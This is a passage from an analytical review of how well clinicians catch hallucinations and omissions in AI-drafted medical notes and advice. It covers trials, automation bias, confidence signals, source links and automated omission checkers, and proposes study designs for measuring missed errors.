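In the vendor comparison by Palm and colleagues, 31% of scribe notes and 20% of physicians' notes contained hallucinations. At those rates, reviewed drafts would contain hallucinations less often than physicians' notes if reviewers missed less than about 65% (20 ÷ 31) of the hallucinations in the drafts. Clinicians in the paediatric discharge trial left in only 18% of unsupported additions, so reviewers might well miss less than that.

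In the study of discharge narratives by Williams and colleagues, the model's narratives had about twice as many omissions as the physicians' (1.75 against 0.86 each), which puts the break-even miss rate at 49%. In *CARE*, clinicians with the source beside them missed about half of omissions, so on these numbers the model's narratives would have about as many omissions after review as the physicians'. Both estimates use a miss rate from a different kind of document, and neither includes mistakes that reviewers add. They do show that the answer can differ between kinds of error in the same draft.

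### Why advice is a different case

For advice, the calculation needs another term, because a reviewer can reject a correct suggestion as well as accept a wrong one:

wrong decisions = 1,000 × [p × m + (1 − p) × d]

Here p is the share of advice that is wrong, m is the share of wrong advice after which the physician ends up wrong, and d is the share of correct advice after which the physician still ends up wrong. In the dermatology study with citations, the model was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions. Physicians ended up wrong in 61 of those, and in 67 of the 644 where the model was right:

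1,000 × (0.125 × 0.663 + 0.875 × 0.104) ≈ 83 + 91 = 174

The second term is larger, so persuasive wording could help with advice. If one answer in eight is wrong, getting physicians to accept an additional 1% of the right answers prevents as many errors as accepting an additional 7% of the wrong answers causes. Weighting the errors by severity could change that balance.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 trial in which physicians gained little from GPT-4. Access to the model raised their scores by 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it (2 to 30).

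Some physicians may have seen excellent answers and rejected them, but many may never have seen answers as good as those GPT-4 produced alone. The physicians wrote their own prompts, while the researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 alone over several rounds. Goh and colleagues suggest training clinicians in prompting or building good prompts into the software. Physicians also earned points for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, so a 16-point lead doesn't mean 16 more correct diagnoses in every hundred.

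The model in that trial is now three years old, and newer models would probably do better on such cases. That strengthens the argument for deferring to a model's diagnosis, but not to its version of a visit note. Better medical knowledge doesn't let a model work out what a patient said when the recording is inaudible. The clinician heard the answer, so replacing the clinician's version with the model's makes the note worse.

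### Trials that followed patients

The group that studied the Kenyan clinics also ran a randomised trial there in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The group assigned 103 clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe after a three-year diploma, to work with or without an updated version of the tool. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral or a missed diagnosis.

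Expert reviewers rated notes better in every respect when clinicians had the tool. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect.

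The notes were rated better, but patients' health did not demonstrably improve. There is also no sign that the notes concealed worse care, since the interval allows only a small increase in failures. Any benefit might have been small because clinicians often did not follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that the tool had marked as critical and considered 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 195. The experts judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified, and at least 634 of those decisions concerned advice the experts considered safe.

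MedPath lists an intensive care trial that will compare 90-day mortality, but trials of advice can't settle how much harm errors in signed notes cause. A trial of notes would have to be very large. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. Many documentation errors would also take longer than 14 days to cause harm. A false allergy causes harm when the patient next needs the drug, which may be years after the clinician signed the note.

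## Ways to help reviewers find more errors

Reviewers miss errors for several reasons, and most remedies address only one of them. A warning should make a clinician more suspicious of a draft, a link to its source makes a statement quicker to check, and an automated checker marks places where something may be wrong or missing. Researchers have more often measured whether clinicians like these tools than whether clinicians catch more errors with them.

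### Warnings and confidence signals

Physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when a model's advice was flawed. A randomised trial from June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, therefore tested a nudge at the moment of decision, which combined the model's baseline accuracy with a colour-coded signal of its confidence. The trial's 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases.

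The baseline accuracy is the same for every answer, so it can make physicians more cautious in general but can't show them which answers to doubt. In signal detection terms, it lowers their threshold for rejecting advice, so they will probably reject more good advice too. A colour that changes from answer to answer can help them tell good advice from bad, if it tracks whether the answer is right. Because the nudge combines the baseline accuracy with the colour, comparing results with and without the nudge can't separate their effects.

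A confidence signal can also do harm, because physicians may check less when a wrong answer appears in green. Suppose that physicians miss 50 of every 100 wrong answers when there are no colours. With colours, they miss 25% of the wrong answers marked red and 70% of those marked green (all figures invented):

| Per 100 wrong answers | Signal marks 60 red | Signal marks 20 red |
|---|---|---|
| Red answers missed | 15 | 5 |
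| Green answers missed | 28 | 56 |
| Total missed | 43 | 61 |

In this example, the signal has to mark at least 44% of wrong answers red before it does any good.

Models' statements of confidence may not be reliable enough to show reviewers where errors are likely. Omar (2025) found that even the most accurate models tested on clinical questions expressed almost the same confidence in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Newer models may judge their confidence better, and developers can also estimate it in other ways, such as asking a model the same question several times and seeing how often the answer changes.

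Experts also accept wrong predictions that come with an uncertainty score. In a small user study in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), they agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. They might have agreed more often without the scores, so this doesn't show the scores were useless. The researchers then added an explanation of where the uncertainty came from. In four instances where the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low, the explanation made experts more confident because it matched their own doubts. Explanations of uncertainty that experts find sensible can apparently make them trust a model more, even when its answer is wrong.

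Showing clinicians actual errors might help more than a general warning. In a survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, respondents reported checking 70% of model-drafted content on average. Those who had come across errors checked more completely, and those who trusted the tools more checked less. But the survey can't show whether seeing errors led people to check more, because people who check carefully will also find more errors.

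### Deciding before reading the draft

When physicians see the AI's output may matter as much as any warning. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians did so particularly when the model's explanation came first. An obvious remedy is to hide the model's answer until physicians have given their own.

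Answering each question before seeing the model's advice doesn't fully protect reviewers. The dermatology physicians who did this had their own answers to compare with the advice, but they still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

A clinician could write down the diagnosis, any medication changes and any allergies before opening the draft of a visit note, then check the draft against that list for omissions. This would take some of the time the draft is meant to save, which is probably why products don't require it.

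### Links from each statement to the source

To check a statement in a discharge summary, a reviewer normally has to find the right note among dozens and then the right line in that note. If each check takes a minute, 30 statements take half an hour. A link that opens the note at the right line might cut each check to ten seconds and the total to five minutes. These figures are illustrative.

Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe how one such tool works:

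1. Software splits the source notes into sentences and turns each sentence, in the notes and in the summary, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, it picks the most similar sentence in the note that the summary sentence came from.
3. When a clinician clicks on the summary sentence, the note opens beside it with the matching sentence highlighted.
4. If the similarity score is at least 0.70, the software classes the summary sentence as verified.

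In late 2023 and early 2024, 46 clinicians and medical students tried the tool on invented patient charts. They gave it an average of 86 out of 100 for usability, and many said it made checking easier. But the researchers didn't measure how long checks took or whether participants found more errors. All three researchers hold equity in the company that developed the tool.

Similarity is a risky test of whether a statement is true. "Pain in the left knee" is very similar to "pain in the right knee", so software could classify a sentence as verified even if it names the wrong knee. A clinician who relies on that classification won't see the mistake unless they click the link.

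A correct link can also show too little of the source. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues audited, two scribes recorded a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it. A link to the sentence where the clinician first proposed the treatment would seem to confirm the note, and the reviewer would have to read on to find the retraction. This is a worry because, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, physicians resisted wrong advice far less often when they thought a citation supported it.

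Participants in the usability study said they wanted to check selected statements, mainly important or unexpected ones. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it misses the errors that reviewers most need help with. A plausible substitution, such as an antihistamine in place of a moisturiser, doesn't look unexpected, and an omission leaves no statement for reviewers to check.

Links can also fail to save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 model-drafted reports that paired each section of text with the relevant chart. They found the evidence easy to locate but still checked everything, so their overall review time didn't change. That may disappoint a hospital that wants faster documentation, but the continued checking is reassuring about safety.

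Hospitals are adopting links from AI-written text to source notes with little evidence that the links help reviewers miss fewer errors. NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note after a study there raised concerns about errors convincing clinicians, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Another hospital tool, MedAgentBrief, linked each statement in its discharge-summary drafts to a source note, and epocrates reports that physicians never flagged a wrong citation in a ten-week pilot. Either the links were very accurate or physicians seldom followed them. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in summaries of medical records to their source passages and found that the links helped readers answer questions, so links can improve understanding when people use them.

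### Automated checkers and missing facts

A second model, often called a judge, can compare the draft with the source record before a clinician sees it. In their August 2026 companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested whether judges detect omissions, using 500 pairs of clinical notes. The notes in each pair are identical except for one planted error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note omits a fact established in the transcript, and in the other 202 it contains an added or altered statement.

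Each of eight judge designs scored the notes separately. The researchers calculated how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean version, counting ties as half. A judge that guesses would get 0.5. The eight designs' results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

According to Fox and colleagues, the judge catches false statements more easily than omissions because a false statement gives it something to look up. If a note says that the patient is allergic to aspirin, the judge can search the transcript for an allergy. When asked whether anything is missing, it has nothing to search for. The physicians who edited the simulated patient replies showed no such gap between omissions and other errors.

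Telling the judge more firmly to look for omissions mostly makes it flag more notes of every kind. When the researchers added an instruction to check the *MEDEC* texts for completeness, the judge got no better at telling flawed texts from sound ones. It flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts, up from 87.8%, but also 72.9% of the sound ones, up from 52.8%.

What did help was to break the question into smaller ones:

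1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Further model calls check the list and grade how much each fact matters.
3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all.
4. A fixed rule turns these answers into a flag that names the missing fact.

In the consultation where the scribe left out the suspected gastroenteritis, the judge would only have to check whether the note mentions gastroenteritis, and would no longer have to identify the diagnosis itself. About a third of the improvement came from the list, and the rest came from answering a separate question about each fact.

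GEPA, a program that automatically rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that work best, arrived at the same procedure independently, but in a single prompt. The table compares both methods with the best of the conventional judges, using one note at a time, as a clinic would have to:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judge, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
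| Scoring judge, eight scores | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list, checked in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list, checked in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt finds more omissions at about a tenth of the cost when each consultation has one note. The separate steps raise fewer false alarms, and their flags show the clinician which fact is missing and how serious the omission is. A physician on the team sided with this new method on all ten notes where it and the best conventional judge disagreed completely.

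Even with the better of these results, 63% of notes with omissions go unflagged. True performance may be lower, because the researchers chose the flagging rules after seeing results on this benchmark. On a subset they had set aside earlier, the method with separate steps flagged 20.6% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of clean ones. Both methods also fail when the missing fact appears elsewhere in the note, such as when the examination section omits a finding that the conclusion mentions.

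The thresholds didn't carry over to 261 notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to recalibrate a checker on its own notes before relying on it. The flags were still useful to a reviewer, though. When the separate-step method flagged a scribe note with a verified omission, it named the same missing fact as the earlier audit three quarters of the time.

### Why a checker's usual scores can mislead

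Pairs of notes are also good for exposing a checker that flags nearly everything. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models on pairs of notes that differed by one sentence, in English, Chinese and Japanese. A model got credit for a pair only if it flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one.

A model that flips a coin for each note would get 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs right. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than random guessing on this measure, although their ordinary scores looked moderate. The most common ordinary score, F1, combines the share of flawed notes that a model flags (recall) with the share of its flags that are right (precision). If half the notes are flawed, a model that flags every note has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5:

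F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ (0.5 + 1) ≈ 0.67

That looks respectable, but the model gets no pairs right. A model can't get a larger share of pairs right than the share of sound notes it clears, so o1-preview, which flagged about 62% of the sound texts in *MEDEC*, could have got at most about 38% of pairs right.

When models flagged both notes in a pair, they usually pointed to the right sentence in the flawed one. They could locate where an error might be, but could not determine whether there was one. Such a model might still help by showing a clinician which sentence to check, as long as the clinician doesn't assume that a flagged sentence is wrong.

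The largest models tested had 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the best current models may do much better. The test also covered only substituted content. The result is a reason to distrust F1 when choosing a checker, but it is weaker evidence about what the best checkers can do.

### Learning what clinicians leave in

For a hospital stay, a checker has to decide which of several hundred sentences in the notes belong in the summary. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this decision, using 5,000 past admissions to learn which sentences were reflected in clinicians' own summaries. For a new admission, the model ranks the source sentences and keeps the top 100. A language model then checks whether the drafted summary covers each one, and the tool flags any that are missing. The process takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3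 and 13 cents per summary.

Lin and colleagues compared it with a method that asked a language model to judge the importance of every sentence. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates from each method for 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them:

| | OmitEHR | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
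| Candidates confirmed by both | 71 of 250 | 17 of 250 |
| Summaries with at least one omission confirmed by both | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

Almost every drafted summary therefore lacked something that two clinicians would have wanted in it. But the two agreed on only half of the omissions that either confirmed, so whether an omission counts depends heavily on who is reading. They also saw a short model-written rationale for each candidate and no deliberately unimportant candidates for comparison. They may have confirmed some omissions only because the tool proposed them, as may have happened when Fox and colleagues' clinicians upheld every rejected error they saw.

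Lin and colleagues couldn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. The number could be large. On average, the 100 top-ranked sentences included only about 52% of those that the team's labels marked as belonging in the summary, though many sentences in a chart repeat one another. A tool that learns from clinicians' summaries will also tend to miss what they omit. If doctors routinely leave out a patient's difficulty getting to the clinic, OmitEHR probably won't flag it.

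### What clinicians do with flags

A checker helps patients only if clinicians act on its flags, and *CARE* is one of the few studies that observed them doing so. Its checker scores every source sentence for importance and for how likely the summary is to lack it, then highlights the sentences that exceed a threshold on both scores. Bedi and colleagues set the thresholds so that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions would go unhighlighted. This guarantee covers omissions as another model defines them. To meet it for long hospital stays, the checker highlights about 236 of 358 source sentences, which saves the clinician only a third of the reading.

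Three clinicians, all co-authors, did 75 reviews of summaries, 37 with flags and 38 without. Flags increased coverage of omissions from 50.4% to 79.0% without increasing review time. But coverage includes any omission highlighted by either the clinician or the checker, so an omission counted even if the clinician ignored a correct flag. The share of omissions that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

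The flags didn't improve the final summaries either. According to a model's assessment, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Clinicians also edited flagged and unflagged sentences at similar rates. One clinician rewrote most summaries from scratch and so had little use for the flags.

False alarms may be part of the reason. Only 17.7% of the omission flags were right when measured against the model's labels. The clinicians' own highlights were no better (15.2%), which suggests that the clinicians and the model disagreed about what was important.

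### Could "no problems found" make reviewers less careful?

If a checker finds no errors in a note, a clinician may reasonably take this as a reason to sign it. How good a reason it is depends on how accurate the checker is. Suppose 15.4% of notes lack something important, as in the audit of three scribes, and the checker performs as well as the single prompt did on the benchmark. Of 1,000 notes, 154 would have an omission. The checker would flag about 57 of these, along with 52 notes that had no omission. Of the 891 notes it cleared, 97 would still have an omission. A clear result would thus lower the risk of an omission from 15.4% to 10.9%.

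Reviewers who relax completely after a clear result could therefore miss more errors than they would without a checker. The share of omissions they catch is

share flagged × share of flags acted on + (1 − share flagged) × share caught after a clear result

Suppose that reviewers without a checker catch half of omissions. If they act on every correct flag, the checker helps as long as they still catch at least 21% of the omissions it doesn't flag. If they act on only two thirds of correct flags, roughly the proportion in *CARE*, they need to catch at least 40%, so they can't become much less careful. The calculation also ignores other kinds of error. A reviewer who is told that a note is fine may stop looking for wrong doses, which an omission checker doesn't check.

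Some evidence exists on whether reviewers relax, but it conflicts. In *CARE*, flags covered an average of 56.7% of the omissions, and clinicians found another 22.3% themselves. They therefore found about half of the unflagged omissions, almost exactly the share of omissions they found when they worked without flags, so they evidently kept looking. But these clinicians had helped write the paper, had been asked to search for omissions, saw about 25 flags per review and never received a message that all was well.

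The breast-screening study suggests the opposite, because readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. It may be the better guide, since an unmarked mammogram is more like a "no problems found" message than a summary covered in flags is. Researchers could test this by giving clinicians the same flawed drafts with either a "no problems found" message or no message. They could also test a message that states what the software did and did not check, such as "allergies and medicines compared with the transcript; examination findings not checked".

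### Better studies and audits

Audits of drafts in clinical use should keep every version of the text. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* shows that this is feasible. For each consultation over 28 days at a Melbourne hospital, the researchers collected the transcript, the scribe's uncorrected note and the note that the clinician entered in the record. By comparing all three, an auditor can usually tell which errors the clinician removed, left or added.

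The auditor also needs to publish the standard for counting something as an error. The share of scribe notes that fail depends so heavily on that standard that a hospital comparing two products by their vendors' own error rates could easily choose the worse one. Fox and colleagues suggest that buyers ask which instrument produced a rate. Buyers could go further and score both products' notes with the same instrument.

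Rating studies should give raters the source record and report errors separately from quality, so that good organisation can't offset a wrong dose. They should also plant errors to measure how many raters miss. If raters catch 60% of planted omissions and report 30 natural ones, the true number of natural omissions is probably closer to 50 (30 ÷ 0.6), assuming the planted ones are as hard to find.

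In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha and colleagues required every error planted in the hospital notes to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This ensures that the error is real, but it also lets an attentive reader find it without checking a source. The invented aspirin allergy in a scribe's note contradicted nothing else on the page. A study of clinical review should include both kinds of error and report, for each one, which sources, if any, a reviewer would need to open to find it.

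### The missing experiment

None of these remedies shows how far polished prose is to blame for missed errors. A workable design for the experiment that could show it would go as follows:

1. Clinicians watch a recorded consultation, so that they have some memory of the visit, and later review its note with the transcript available.
2. Each note exists in a polished and a plain version with the same facts, the same errors and the same degree of certainty. The plain version has clumsier sentences and a less helpful layout. Other clinicians check that nothing else differs.
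3. Each note also exists without the error, so that researchers can count false alarms.
4. A computer randomly assigns versions, and no clinician sees the same consultation twice. Most notes a clinician sees are sound.
5. Clinicians edit the notes until they would sign them. The main outcome is whether the planted error is still there. The software also records time spent and whether the clinician opened the transcript.

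The two versions should express the same certainty and use the same abbreviations, because "contusion" and "possible contusion" are different claims, and writing out an abbreviation changes more than the style. Assertiveness needs a separate test, preferably with advice, because a model can recommend the same treatment firmly or tentatively.

The same experiment could vary other possible causes:

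| Possible cause | What to vary | Result if it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The prose | Polished or plain version | More misses in polished notes, whatever the label |
| Trust in the machine | Label naming a model or a colleague as author | Misses change with the label, whatever the style |
| Lack of time | Two or six minutes per note | Fewer misses with more time |
| Difficulty of checking | Links to the transcript or none | Fewer misses with links |

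The causes may also combine. If polish matters mainly when time is short, the gap in missed errors between the two versions should shrink when clinicians have six minutes to review. If polish leads to missed errors by discouraging checks, clinicians should open the transcript less often for polished notes. And if clinicians miss more errors in polished notes but also raise fewer false alarms, polish has probably made them more reluctant to change a note without making them less able to see errors.

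The study would have to be larger than most in this field. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need about 385 reviews of a flawed note in each style:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

If each clinician reviews 40 notes, including two flawed polished notes and two flawed plain ones, that takes about 193 clinicians. The exact number depends on how much clinicians differ. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians each reviewed four flawed drafts, for a total of 80 reviews. If those reviews had been split between two styles, the simulation could have detected only a gap of at least about 30 percentage points.
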